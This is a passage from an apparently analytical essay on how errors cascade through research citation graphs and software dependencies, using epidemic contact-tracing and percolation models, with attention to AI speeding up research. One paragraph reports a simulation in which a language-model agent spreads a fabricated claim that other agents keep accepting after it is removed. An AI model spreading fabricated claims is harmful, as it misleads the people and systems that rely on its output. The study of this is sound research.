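Keeping the lag at two years may be optimistic, since L could grow if faster output overloads the people who check results. Assuming that every error comes to light is also optimistic. If people only ever expose a share c of contaminated results, the rest stay in use, and κ(1 − c(1 − F)) replaces κF in the threshold condition. For κ = 1.5 and c = 50%, the new expression equals 1.04 at the original speed, so this field would be slightly past the threshold before AI arrived.

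Research can also stay in use after its errors are exposed. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 in the year after that. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, but based on these figures, L should probably include a year or two of continued use after the official notice.

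An AI system's training data may include a retracted paper but not the notice of its retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* looked for retracted papers in a collection of scientific text used for training and, for 115 of 145 papers, found no mention of the retraction there. A model that relied only on its training would have been exposed to the finding but not the retraction. An agent that looks up each paper's status before using it would avoid this problem, at least for errors that led to a formal retraction.

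### A model with a check at every step

Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, proposes a branching model for institutions in which AI systems make decisions faster than people can verify them. A wrong decision affects β later decisions on average. Some of the errors stop because people can authenticate where a piece of information came from, which they can do for a share ρ of it. Others stop because the people or systems making a later decision catch the error, with probability τ. (This τ is a probability and has nothing to do with age.) The spread number is

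R = β(1 − ρ)(1 − τ)(1 − γρτ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how the two safeguards interact. Without authentication, errors die out only if τ is at least 1 − 1/β. When each decision affects ten others, checks must catch 90% of errors, and when it affects fifty they must catch 98%. Both values of β are illustrations. The formula has no time in it, so AI matters only by raising β, which makes it hard to compare with a model in which the harm comes from the lag.

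The interaction term in Orban's formula looks wrong. Take β = 10 and suppose people can authenticate half of all information. If the two safeguards work independently, checks must catch 80% of errors. With γ = 1, the formula lowers this to 69%. Orban's reason is that errors that get past one safeguard tend to get past the other. But that would make an error more likely to get past both, so the requirement should rise above 80%. Orban's other versions of the term give 57% and 77%, which are also too low.

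Orban also expects cascade depths to follow a power law whenever R is above 1, but in standard branching processes the power law appears near R = 1. *Recursive contact tracing in Reed-Frost epidemic models* (Shivam, Bulchandani and Sondhi, 2021) simulated epidemics among 50,000 people. Outbreak sizes followed a power law near R = 1, but far above it outbreaks were either small or very large, with few in between.

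Nobody has measured the parameters. Orban describes the formula as a starting assumption to test, and proposes a 12-week trial in which researchers would plant harmless false claims in made-up applications to twenty grant review panels and track how far the claims spread. This would be useful for any of the models here because it would measure R directly.

### Recalling everything built on an error

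The discussion so far has assumed that each contaminated result is found separately, but researchers who find one error can also look for related ones. In forward tracing, they follow the dependency graph from a wrong result to the results that use it. In backward tracing, they start from a failure in later work and look for its source, which is how the gap in the quantum Stein's lemma was found. Epidemiologists call the same procedure contact tracing, and they have worked out how effective it must be to contain an outbreak.

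Removing only the source of an error may achieve little. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes simulations in which one language-model agent spreads a fabricated claim to others. When the experimenters removed that agent after five rounds but left its articles online, the other agents went on accepting the claim at nearly the same rate. The experimenters issued no correction in this test, so it does not show how well a proper recall would work.

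*A model for an epidemic with contact tracing and cluster isolation* (Bertoin, 2022) gives the simplest condition for tracing to succeed. In the model, only some infections are traceable. People linked by traceable infections form a cluster, and the authorities isolate the whole cluster as soon as one member tests positive. The epidemic is certain to end if and only if each infected person's detection rate is at least as high as the rate at which that person causes untraceable infections. The number of traceable infections doesn't affect this condition, because a larger cluster causes more untraceable infections but also has more members who might test positive, and the two effects cancel exactly.

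Suppose a contaminated result contaminates two others a year, and people find each contaminated result after two years on average. Without tracing, each would contaminate four others on average (R = 4). With instant tracing, every cascade ends if people can trace at least 75% of the links. If reuse becomes ten times as fast but detection doesn't speed up, they must be able to trace at least 97.5%.

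This assumes that detection can happen at any moment, including straight after release. Barlow (2022), in *A branching process with contact tracing*, adds a lag. A contaminated individual can only come to light b generations after infection. Tracing then runs in both directions, and each link is traceable with probability α. Barlow's condition for extinction again comes from counting new clusters. If detection is certain once the b generations have passed, every cascade dies out when

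R(1 − α)·[1 + Rα + (Rα)² + … + (Rα)^(b−1)] ≤ 1

The terms in the square brackets count the members of a cluster, generation by generation, up to its discovery. Each member starts R(1 − α) new clusters through untraceable links, so the condition requires a cluster to start at most one new cluster, on average, before it is discovered. If some individuals are never discovered, the sum has more terms and the condition is stricter.

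The table applies the condition to research, with each contaminated result contaminating two others in the next round.

| Rounds of research before exposure | Share of links that may be untraceable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.05% |

Barlow proves that for long lags the tolerable share of missing links shrinks in proportion to R^(−b), so here each extra round of lag roughly halves it. If research became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same in calendar time, a field that used to find errors after one round would find them after ten. It could then tolerate losing track of only one link in two thousand.

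Under the same speed-up, Bertoin's condition tightens tenfold and Barlow's tightens a thousandfold. They differ because in Bertoin's model a few errors are found almost immediately and the clusters around them are removed, while in Barlow's nothing happens until b rounds have passed. Real research probably falls between the two, since some errors are obvious to the first careful reader. Either way, a few very early detections seem to help a great deal, provided that people follow them up.

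Tracing can also make up for low coverage. Barlow shows that if detection is immediate but catches only a share p of contaminated results, tracing a share α of links is enough to end every cascade when α is at least 1 − p/R. With R = 2 and checks that catch one contaminated result in five, tracing 90% of links is enough, whereas without tracing the checks would have to catch half of contaminated results.

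*A growth-fragmentation-isolation process on random recursive trees and contact tracing* (Bansaye, Gu and Yuan, 2021) models epidemics in which records of who infected whom gradually disappear. The epidemic is certain to end if infections are detected at least as fast as links are lost, however quickly the infection spreads. Research doesn't lose its links this way, because reference lists are permanent. But the lists don't mark which references are essential, and perhaps only the authors know. AI systems that record dependences between claims, as EULER does, could make nearly all links within their own output traceable (α close to 1), but not links to papers outside the system.

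Citations are a poor substitute for such records. Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether papers that cited already retracted work were more likely to be retracted later, using 10.5 million biomedical papers and fixing the predictions before looking at the outcomes. Their odds of retraction were about three times those of other papers in the same journal and year. But 84% of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work. Of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, journals later retracted only nine. Many of the 1,000 were reviews, which journals almost never retract, and leaving reviews out raised the number to 22. Mohasel Arjomandi points out that one could not tell from earlier work whether citing retracted papers raises the risk or whether both have a common cause, such as paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers). Journals also rarely retract a paper just because one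 of its inputs failed, so the study can't show how much error spreads through citations. It does suggest that a recall based on citations would flag many papers for each one that journals later retract.

Past recalls can also make error cascades look smaller than they are. Bertoin found that in a growing epidemic, the clusters already isolated are smaller, on average, than a typical cluster will be when someone detects it. Most clusters in a growing epidemic are recent, so the ones already isolated are disproportionately ones caught early. The same bias would affect an estimate of the usual size of an error cascade based on the recalls completed so far in a fast-growing field.

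### When the recall itself is slow

Both Bertoin and Barlow assume that tracing takes no time. Müller and Koopmann (2016), in *The effect of delay on contact tracing*, worked out what happens when it does. Let D be the average time for which a contaminated result would keep spreading errors without tracing, and let T be the time between the discovery of one contaminated result and the tracing of its neighbours. Let c be the share of contaminated results whose discovery starts a trace and α the chance of tracing each link. For a fixed delay, tracing lowers the spread number to about

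R − ½·c·α·R(R + 1)·e^(−T/D)

With R = 2, c = 90% and α = 30%, instant tracing reduces the spread number to 1.19, while tracing after a delay of D reduces it only to 1.70. The formula is an approximation for small α. In Müller and Koopmann's simulations, it worked well at α = 30% and noticeably less well at α = 80%.

Only the ratio of T to D matters, which qualifies the earlier result about equal speed-ups. Suppose D is two years and T, the time it takes to track down the dependents of a wrong result, is two months. Tracing then has 92% of the effect it would have with no delay. If AI speeds up both research and the discovery of errors tenfold, that by itself leaves R unchanged, but tracing keeps only 43% of its effect if T is still two months. To maintain the effect of tracing, a field therefore has to speed up tracing as well as error discovery.

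An uneven delay does less harm than a fixed one with the same average. When T equals D, a fixed delay leaves 37% of the effect and an exponentially distributed one leaves 50%, because the quick recalls gain more than the slow ones lose. Müller and Koopmann conclude that tracing programmes should avoid very long delays, after which tracing has almost no effect. For research, one could add that a few recalls within days may prevent more damage than a uniform procedure that takes months.

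Backward tracing contributes R² to the factor R(R + 1) and forward tracing contributes only R, so at R = 2, two-thirds of the benefit comes from tracing backward. A flawed result with many descendants has many chances to be found through one of them, and it is also the most worth removing.

A latency period, when a person is infected but can't yet infect others, changes the balance. In research, this is the time between the release of a contaminated result and the release of the first work that uses it. If forward tracing takes exactly as long as the latency period, the two delays cancel out, and if it is faster, it works better than it would with neither delay. When people take six months to write a paper, a recall that takes six weeks can reach them before they publish. The same recall would come too late for AI agents that build on a result within hours.

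### Why a later retraction can reach more people

All these models imply that finding errors sooner is better, but a model of how news of retractions travels seems to imply otherwise. In *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor simulated agents who meet in random pairs. Each agent has heard nothing, believes a false finding, or knows that the finding has been retracted. A believer always convinces an agent who has heard nothing. An agent who knows about the retraction corrects believers but doesn't mention it to agents who have heard nothing, because a retraction only interests people who have heard of the finding.

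If agents keep sharing forever, every false belief eventually disappears. If they lose interest after a while, some believers never hear the correction. With 100 agents who each share news for 200 steps, a longer delay before the retraction leaves fewer false beliefs at the end. When the retraction is issued at the start, one agent believes the false finding, one knows about the retraction and 98 have heard nothing. The believer is 98 times as likely to meet someone who can pick up the finding as to meet the one who can correct it, and agents may stop sharing the retraction before it reaches anybody who needs it. Once most agents believe the finding, almost every conversation with an agent who knows about the retraction passes it on to a believer.

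Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested the idea on 5,256 retracted papers, which they matched with unretracted papers from the same year, venue and field with the same number of citations. Papers with more citations before retraction lost more of them afterwards. The proportional loss also tended to be larger, though the difference between the two most-cited groups wasn't statistically significant. Highly cited papers also got more online attention around the time of retraction, but the time between publication and retraction had no significant effect on that attention after controlling for citations. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which delay helps only by letting the finding become widely known, but it isn't a reason for journals to delay retractions.

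A stronger reason not to wait is that, in the model, delay usually increases the number of agents who believe the false finding at some point, even when it reduces the number who still believe it at the end. The number who ever believed it matters more for research that builds on itself, because someone who believed a wrong result for a year may have published work that depends on it, and hearing about the retraction later doesn't repair that work. Delay increases L, which raises both R and F.

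A better solution is to keep early retractions from going stale. LaCroix and colleagues suggest that journals and search engines, which reach most of a field, should keep announcing a retraction indefinitely. That would bring the system closer to the version of the model in which false beliefs always die out. They also found that retractions work best when they come from the source of the original finding, because the correction can then spread along the same paths as the error. When a separate research community issues the correction, the group that started the false belief may keep believing it much longer.

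### Where the comparison with epidemics breaks down

An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect. Shivam and colleagues found that this slowdown makes outbreaks easier to contain in small populations than branching models suggest. Research has no fixed population to use up, because it keeps producing new results that can be contaminated. The contaminated share levels off in the equation for x only because a result with two contaminated inputs counts once.

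Unlike patients, who recover by themselves, wrong results also stay wrong until someone repairs them. They stop spreading when people expose them or lose interest in them. The age distribution a(τ) accounts for the loss of interest. But a repair can restore a whole group of dependent results at once, as the new proofs of the quantum Stein's lemma did, which has no equivalent in an epidemic.

In a branching process each case has a single source, but a result can have several contaminated inputs. Shivam and colleagues faced a similar problem when they simulated tracing on general networks, where a person may have several infected neighbours and the traced cluster can contain loops. Extra inputs help a recall because each offers another route to the contaminated result, but they make repair harder because fixing one input doesn't make the result sound if another is still wrong.

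The tracing models also treat testing as easier than it is in research. Barlow assumes that tracers can tell with certainty whether a person they reach is infected. An expert may need weeks to find out whether a theorem still holds without a lemma it relied on, and often it does hold. In the ten-result graph, withdrawing every result that cites result 2, directly or indirectly, would remove four sound results, and checking them all first would add to the tracing delay T.

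Finally, a researcher can check an earlier result before using it, and may catch an error that nobody has exposed yet. People seldom know whether someone is infectious before meeting them, and none of these epidemic models includes a way to find out.

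## The effect of heavily used results

The spread number R is an average over all contaminated results, but researchers use some results far more than others. Thousands of papers may rely on one standard dataset, while few rely on a typical paper. This unevenness affects how much damage one error does and can affect whether errors die out.

Physicists study this kind of question with percolation theory. They keep each arrow in a citation graph with probability p, the chance that the citation is an essential dependence, and delete the rest. An error in one result then spreads along the remaining arrows to later results. At low p, it reaches only a handful of results, however large the graph is. Above a threshold, it may reach a fixed fraction of the graph, so a literature ten times as large would have ten times as many damaged results.

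### The threshold in a random graph

*Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2001) derives the threshold for random graphs whose links have a direction. Let j be the number of earlier results that a result uses, and k the number of later results that use it. Both have the same average, z, because every link counts once toward j and once toward k.

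An error travels along arrows, and more arrows lead to results with many inputs. A result with six inputs is six times as likely to lie at the end of a random arrow as a result with one. After weighting by j in this way, the results that an error reaches have ⟨jk⟩/z later users on average, where ⟨jk⟩ is the average of j times k over all results. Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues (2002), in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, added the case where only some of the graph remains. One error can reach a fixed fraction of the graph if

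p·⟨jk⟩/z > 1

The left-hand side is the spread number R when nobody finds the error. If the number of inputs a result has is unrelated to how often people use it, ⟨jk⟩ equals z² and the condition becomes pz > 1, which is the same threshold as before because pz is κ. Uneven use alone therefore doesn't change the threshold, but it does concentrate the damage in a few large cascades. The threshold changes when heavily used results also have unusually many or few inputs.

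Suppose one result in ten is a hub that eight later results use, and nobody uses the other nine. If every use is essential, κ is 0.8. The table shows what happens for different numbers of inputs per hub, with ε = 1% and no checking. The contaminated shares come from applying the earlier contamination equation separately to hubs and other results.

| Average inputs per hub | ⟨jk⟩ | R | Contaminated share |
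|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.8, the same as other results | 0.64 | 0.8 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 46% |

Hubs with no inputs might be measured constants, and an error in one spoils eight later results but spreads no further. Hubs with two inputs might be simulation packages built on other packages. An error in one also spoils eight results, but on average two of those are hubs, and each spoils eight more. The field whose hubs have two inputs is in the runaway regime even though κ is below 1, so a low average number of essential dependences doesn't guarantee that a field is safe.

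The correlation between inputs and uses can be strong in real networks. Schwartz and colleagues measured ⟨jk⟩ at about 200 on the University of Notre Dame's website, where pages had 4.6 links on average. It would have been about 21 if incoming and outgoing links were unrelated. The higher value lowers the threshold for p from 22% to about 2%. Anyone with a citation database could make the same measurement for research, but the correlation for essential dependences might differ from the one for citations.

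### Why time order matters

The formula assumes that arrows can join any two results, but a paper can only use earlier ones. Karrer and Newman compared the two cases in *Random acyclic networks* (2009), using 27,221 papers on high-energy physics theory. They found the ordinary random graph "entirely incompatible" with the pattern of citations over time. A model that keeps each paper's number of links but attaches each reference at random to an earlier paper fitted well on average.

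Time order can make the formula too pessimistic. In one of Karrer and Newman's examples, a graph from the study of food webs, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked and all links point backward. The formula puts this graph's threshold at an average of 1.5 links per node. But at that average, the newest node has an expected ancestry of only about 20 nodes, counting itself, even in an enormous graph. In a graph the size of the physics literature, ancestries would approach the size of the whole graph only at about five links per node.

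It can also be too optimistic. *Are randomly grown graphs really random?* (Callaway, Hopcroft and colleagues, 2001) studies a graph that gains one node per step and sometimes a link between two random nodes. A connected cluster containing a fixed fraction of the graph appears at half the density needed in a static graph with the same distribution of links per node. Older nodes have had more time to gain links, and they tend to link to each other. The factor of two doesn't carry over to research because the links in this model have no direction, but older results have also had more time to gain users.

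In a simple model, an error in an older result contaminates more of the literature. Suppose each new result takes κ essential inputs at random from all earlier results. If an error has contaminated D of the m existing results, it contaminates the next one with probability of about κD/m. An error in the i-th result therefore contaminates about (n/i)^κ of the first n results, as long as this is a small share of the total. With κ = 1.5, an error in the 100th of 10,000 results contaminates about 1,000, while an error in the 5,000th contaminates about three.

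So a growing literature has heavily used results even if nobody prefers popular ones. *Ancestries in random d-DAGs* (2026) covers graphs in which each node uses exactly d earlier nodes chosen at random. The expected number of earlier nodes that several of the newest nodes all depend on grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), where n is the total number of nodes. For d = 2, it grows as the square root of n, so a literature a hundred times as large has ten times as many shared ancestors.

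### Bugs in software

Programs list the other programs they need, so software provides better records of dependence than research does. Challet and Lombardoni (2003), in *Bug propagation and debugging in asymmetric software structures*, examined 1,460 packages on a RedHat Linux computer, along with calls between functions inside Linux, Mozilla, Apache and MySQL. The number of users per component roughly followed a power law, in which the share of components with exactly q users falls as q^(−α). They found α close to 2, which means that about a tenth as many components have at least 100 users as have at least 10. The number of other components each one needs varied much less. Challet and Lombardoni attribute this difference to the programming work needed to use another component, since a component can be reused without any further work on it.

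They then assumed that a bug passes from a component to each of its users with probability p. They concluded that if α is below 3, one bug can affect a finite fraction of the network at any p above zero.

This claim is too strong, because the rule comes from a study of epidemics on undirected networks. In those networks, a node catches and passes on an infection through the same links, so ⟨jk⟩ becomes the average of k². When α is 3 or less, that average increases without limit as the network grows. For directed networks, *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* (2011) finds a zero threshold when every node has equally many incoming and outgoing links, but a nonzero threshold when the two numbers are independent. *Directed extended-range percolation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of models.

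Challet and Lombardoni found that heavily used packages tend to need more packages themselves, so the threshold for software may well be low. It can't be zero if the number of inputs a component needs is limited. If no result has more than J inputs, ⟨jk⟩ is at most Jz, and the threshold for p is at least 1/J. In a field where no paper cites more than 50 others, then, under the formula, a single error can't cause a runaway as long as fewer than 2% of citations are essential.

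Researchers can also measure essential dependence directly in software. *Strong Dependencies between Software Components* (Abate, Boender and colleagues, 2009) studies Debian, a collection of about 22,000 packages, and defines a package as strongly dependent on another if nobody can install the first without the second. A package that needs only one of two others may strongly depend on neither, like result 7 in the ten-result graph.

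In the 2009 release, an average of 36 other packages strongly depended on each package, directly or indirectly. The standard deviation was 480, so a small number of packages accounted for most of these dependences. The average had risen ninefold from 4 in version 2.0, an earlier release, while the average number of packages that listed a given package as a direct dependence had roughly doubled, from 2.3 to 5.1.

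### What happens when one link fails

In *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a network fails when one link is cut. They choose some nodes as the outcomes that matter and measure the share of these that fail. Under their strict rule, a node fails if it loses any input. Under tolerant rules, it fails only if it loses at least a given share of its inputs, and under the most tolerant rule, only if it loses all of them.

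Their main software example is Bioconductor, a collection of packages for analysing biological data. The part they studied has 2,030 packages and 9,496 dependencies, and they designated 1,416 of the packages as outcomes. They cut the link through which the package rtracklayer uses another, GenomicAlignments. Under the strict rule, 442 packages fail, including 342 outcomes (24% of all outcomes). They picked this link with a rule that favours wide reach, so it isn't typical. A package fails here when nobody can install it or rebuild it from source, which is different from giving wrong answers.

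Tolerance for lost inputs greatly reduces the average loss. If a package fails only after losing half of its inputs, cutting one link can start a failure only where the package has one or two inputs. The average loss in Bioconductor falls to 1.6% of its strict value, and 92% of cuts damage no outcomes. But the worst single cut still removes 64% of outcomes, because redundancy elsewhere doesn't help when many packages depend on one component with no alternative.

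Niu and colleagues made the same calculation for 3,920 papers on high-energy physics theory from before 1995, with 12,349 citations between them. With half tolerance, the average loss was 0.8% of its value under the strict rule, and the worst cut removed only 10 of 1,334 outcomes. Nobody observed a paper fail because one of its references did, however, and the strict rule treats every citation as essential. The graph has about 3.2 citations per paper, so if inputs and uses were unrelated, the random-graph formula would put the threshold at about 32% of citations being essential. The citations alone don't show whether the true share is above or below that.

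People who want to find the important links rarely have the complete graph. Niu and colleagues therefore traced back from a sample of outcomes to everything those outcomes relied on. In 1,620 artificial networks, they needed to trace only 7% of outcomes on average to find 90% of the origins, the nodes that rely on nothing earlier. They also ranked the links by how many origin-outcome pairs each one connects, and had to trace 88% of outcomes to get a stable ranking of all the links.

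They found a similar gap in a citation network built from 50 recent works and two generations of their references. After tracing half of the works, they could rank the links they had seen almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.91 with the true order. The correlation across all links was only 0.29, because they hadn't yet seen many of them.

Finding the few most important links is much easier than ranking them all. In the physics graph, Niu and colleagues traced about a fifth of the outcomes and ranked each link by how many of those outcomes lay downstream of it. Under the strict rule, cutting the top 5% of links one at a time caused 93.5% as much damage to the untraced outcomes as the best possible choice. In Bioconductor the figure was 99.6%. With half tolerance, the figure for the physics graph fell to 68%, because counting downstream outcomes does not show which papers have alternatives.

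These tests compare one calculation with another, but Niu and colleagues also used measured responses from genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Choosing regulators by what lay downstream of them captured 69% of the largest possible effect, while choosing at random captured 58%. This modest advantage suggests that rankings based on structure may work less well in practice than in simulations.

### Random and targeted checks

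If a few results support most later work, checking those should prevent more damage than checking results at random. Random checks stop every cascade only if they catch at least 1 − 1/R of contaminated results. In a graph like the Notre Dame website, that would be about 98% if every link were essential. Schwartz and colleagues call this resilience because such a network stays connected after random failures, but in research it means that errors can keep spreading despite random checks.

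In the example with two inputs per hub, suppose reviewers can check one result in ten on release and repair every error they find. Checking results at random lowers the contaminated share from 46% to 36%, while checking all the hubs lowers it to 0.9%. When the hubs have no inputs, the choice matters far less, because the contaminated share is 1.5% with random checks and 0.9% with checks of the hubs. The best targets are therefore results that have both many users and many inputs.

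*Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2022) compares ways of choosing which software to support. In its model of libraries in the Rust programming language, a library becomes more likely to fail when its developers leave or the libraries it needs fail. Schueller and Wachs added up to 100 developers, one per library, and calculated the average reduction in total risk over that range.

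| How they chose the libraries | Average reduction in modelled risk |
|---|---|
| Contribution to risk in the model | 45.3% |
| Number of downloads | 43.7% |
| Number of libraries that depend on it, directly or indirectly | 28.0% |
| Age | 3.6% |
| Stars from users of the website GitHub | 2.0% |
| Random choice | 0.1% |

The advantage of targeting is probably exaggerated, because the same model produced the top ranking and measured its success, and the risk measure gives more weight to libraries with many downloads. Developers leaving is also a different problem from errors in research results. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute entirely to the scoring, and the poor result for stars suggests that popularity can be a bad guide to importance.

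A serious objection to targeted checks is that heavily used results already get more scrutiny. Open-source programmers say that with many eyes all bugs are shallow. If the same is true of research, most of the remaining errors are in results that few people use, and another check of a famous theorem would probably find nothing.

The objection doesn't always hold. In 2012 the Heartbleed bug entered OpenSSL, a security library used across the web, and left roughly half a million servers open to attack. Schueller and Wachs point to OpenSSL as software that people took for granted. The gap in the quantum Stein's lemma also went unnoticed, for about a decade. But these cases became famous because the results were important, so they can't show how common such errors are.

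Suppose each use of a result has a chance q of exposing an error in it, and the damage an error will still do is proportional to the number of times the result has been used, u. The value of checking the result is then proportional to u(1 − q)^u, which is largest when u is about 1/q. If q is 1%, checking a result with 100 uses is worth about four times as much as checking one with 10 uses, but a result with 1,000 uses is hardly worth checking. If using a result almost never exposes its errors, the most heavily used results are still the best ones to check.

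Faster research probably weakens the objection that heavily used results get more scrutiny. If a result takes ten years to gain 100 users, readers have had time to examine it and try to replicate it. If AI agents build on a result within hours, it may gain 100 users before anyone has examined it, so its popularity is poor evidence of scrutiny. Reviewers would also have to predict which new results will be heavily used, because much of the damage may be done before usage figures are available.

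Counting known errors or retractions can't show whether heavily used results are more error-prone than others, since people look harder at popular results and so find more of their errors. A better test would have reviewers check random samples of heavily and lightly used results equally thoroughly, without knowing which are which. For software, Niu and colleagues suggest comparing predicted losses with the actual losses when packages were removed from Bioconductor and a similar collection called CRAN. That would test predictions of how far a failure spreads, but not how often popular packages contain errors.

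The samples might not need to be very large. Suppose an error in a hub does 100 times as much damage as one in an ordinary result, both take the same effort to check, and 2% of ordinary results contain an undetected error. Checking at random is then better than checking hubs first only if fewer than 0.02% of hubs contain an undetected error. If the rate were 0.02%, the chance of finding two or more errors among 300 hubs would be about 1 in 600, so finding two would be strong evidence for checking hubs first.

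## Checking earlier work when building on it

Checking hubs first helps only if somebody knows which results are hubs. Researchers could instead check earlier work whenever they build on it. This takes no central plan, and heavily used results would get checked more often because more people build on them.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues designed the cumulative knowledge process, a random model of a growing body of knowledge, to find out when such checks are enough. Brandenberger and colleagues, who extended the model, ask whether a community that devotes a fixed fraction of its effort to checking can keep a fixed fraction of its knowledge valid. They compare the problem to sending messages over a noisy line, where a sender can get messages through reliably by devoting a fixed fraction of the transmission to redundancy.

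### One step of the process

Results arrive one at a time. In the original model each new result depends on exactly one earlier result, its parent, and every dependence is essential. Each step goes like this:

1. The author chooses a parent from the results that nobody has flagged as false. The chance of choosing a result is proportional to one plus the number of unflagged results already built on it. This rule, called preferential attachment, makes popular results more popular.
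2. With probability ε, the new result has an own error.
3. With probability p, the author runs a check. The check covers the new result and then up to k earlier ones, going back one parent at a time, and stops at the first result that has an own error or a flag.
4. If the check finds such a result, the author flags it and everything on the path from there to the new result.

Here p is the checking probability and k the checking depth, not the p and k of the percolation formulas.

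A check can detect a result's own errors and any flags on it, but it can't directly detect errors inherited from earlier work. A result correctly derived from a wrong one looks sound until someone traces the error to its source. The author who finds the error also flags only one path, so other results that depend on it stay in use. Brandenberger and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that someone who finds an error may tell a few people but has no time to contact everyone downstream. The model is therefore more pessimistic than one based on contact tracing, which tries to reach all dependent results.

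Suppose result A has an own error, the results after it have none, and checks go back two steps.

| New result | Parent | Check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | no | stays in use |
| C | B | no | stays in use |
| D | C | no | stays in use |
| E | B | yes | the check finds the error in A, and the author flags E, B and A |
| F | D | yes | the check covers D and C and finds nothing |
| G | C | yes | the check finds the flag on B, and the author flags G and C |

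When F arrives, only C and D are available. C has one unflagged result built on it and D has none, so their weights are 2 and 1. F's author therefore picks D with probability 1/3. The author then checks the work properly but still publishes a contaminated result, because the nearest flag is three steps back.

At the end, D and F are still in use. Flagging has removed the original error but left a fragment, which is a connected group of contaminated results without flags. D is at the top of this fragment, and its parent is flagged. D can be removed only if someone builds close enough to it for a check to reach that parent.

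### When an error's effects die out

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first studied a simple process that starts with one wrong result and in which later results add no errors of their own. Every result is then contaminated, and they asked whether people eventually flag them all. They call this outcome elimination, and the alternative survival of the error effects.

| Checking depth k | Checking probability p | What they proved |
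|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | at least 6/7 | elimination is certain |
| any | up to 1/4 | the error can survive forever |
| 2 | anything below 1 | the error can survive forever |

Nobody has proved what happens in the original model when p is between 1/4 and 6/7 and checks go back at least three steps. For checks that go back three or four steps, the question is also open when p is above 6/7.

The proof of elimination gives each fragment a score, Φ, that tends to shrink. Φ is the sum of contributions from the fragment's results. A result d steps below the top contributes 2^d times one plus the number of unflagged results built on it. Let D be the same sum without the powers of two. Adding a result under a parent at depth d raises Φ by 3·2^d, with 2^(d+1) from the new result and 2^d from the parent's extra dependent. Averaged over all possible parents, the increase is 3Φ/D.

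A check that reaches the flag above the fragment removes its top. Every remaining result is then at least one step closer to the top of its own fragment, so the score falls by at least half. In a large fragment, the results near enough to the top have a combined weight of at least 2k − 3, so this happens with probability of at least p(2k − 3)/D. The expected change in the score is therefore at most

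(Φ/D)·(3 − p(2k − 3)/2)

The size of the fragment affects only the factor in front. People seldom build near the top of a large fragment, but each new result also adds proportionally less to its score. The bracket is zero at p = 6/7 and k = 5, but the score falls on average even at these values because the inequalities behind the bracket are strict. In small fragments every check reaches the flag, and a similar calculation requires p/2 to be at least 3(1 − p), so p must again be at least 6/7. If a score falls on average, can't go below zero and changes by at least 1 whenever anything happens to it, it must eventually reach zero.

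The proof of survival instead counts fragments and leaves (results that nobody has built on yet), and this count tends to grow. A new result adds a leaf unless its parent was a leaf, and fewer than half of new results have a leaf as their parent. A check lowers the count by at most two. The count therefore rises by more than 1/2 − 2p per step on average, so it tends to grow if p is below 1/4. One step of the written proof assumes that p is at most 1/5, but the inequality behind it works for any p below 1/4. The depth of a check makes no difference, because even one that goes all the way back to the original error leaves the side branches in place.

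Checks of depth k = 2 fail for another reason. When a fragment's top has only one result built on it, the only way to remove the top is to build directly on it. The top's weight stays at 2 while the rest of the fragment grows, so the chance that nobody has built on it after t steps falls only about as fast as 1/t. The average size the fragment reaches before someone does is infinite. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that such a fragment also contains, on average, infinitely many places where similar fragments can start later. Those fragments can start others in turn, and the process can go on forever even if authors check 99% of new results.

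### Corrections to the proofs

In the revised version of the original paper, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues thank Anna Brandenberger and Peter Gacs for finding mistakes. Brandenberger is also the first author of the follow-up paper, so she probably found some of the mistakes because she was building on the work.

The depth needed for elimination is 5. An earlier version gave 4 because it assumed that a check could recognise the top of every fragment as false. That is true of the original wrong result, but the tops of later fragments contain no error of their own, and a check can identify them only by the flag on their parent. Checks therefore have to go back one step further, which changes 2k − 1 to 2k − 3 in the proof.

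The earlier proof of survival also assumed that the count of fragments and leaves changes by a limited amount at each step. But flagging a heavily used result can create any number of fragments at once. The revised proof ignores any increase beyond two per step, and the theorem still holds.

The follow-up paper cites the original for elimination at a depth of 4, in an example meant to show that the product of p and k doesn't decide whether errors die out. The follow-up repeats the original's error in that figure, but this does no harm because the example works equally well with the corrected value. Errors die out at p = 6/7 and k = 5 but can survive at p = 1/4 and k = 20, where the product is larger.

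### How much stays wrong

In the general process, new results can contain errors of their own, so some undetected errors are always present. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that for any chance ε of such an error below 1, sufficiently frequent and deep checks still eventually eliminate the effects of each error. With ε = 10%, their condition holds when the probability of checking is p = 87% and the depth of each check is k = 5.

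Under the same condition, the expected number of contaminated results still in use is at most

ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε)

times the expected number of sound ones. In the example this is 1.4%. Without any checking, a literature in which every result needs exactly one earlier result becomes completely contaminated in the long run, so the checks make an enormous difference. They also do more than stop an error from spreading, since 1.4% is well below ε itself. Authors who check their new results catch most own errors straight away, and those that slip through seldom collect many descendants.

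Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also show that this bound is within a constant factor of the best possible. There are always recent errors that nobody has built on, and in this model people find an unchecked error only by building on it or on something that depends on it.

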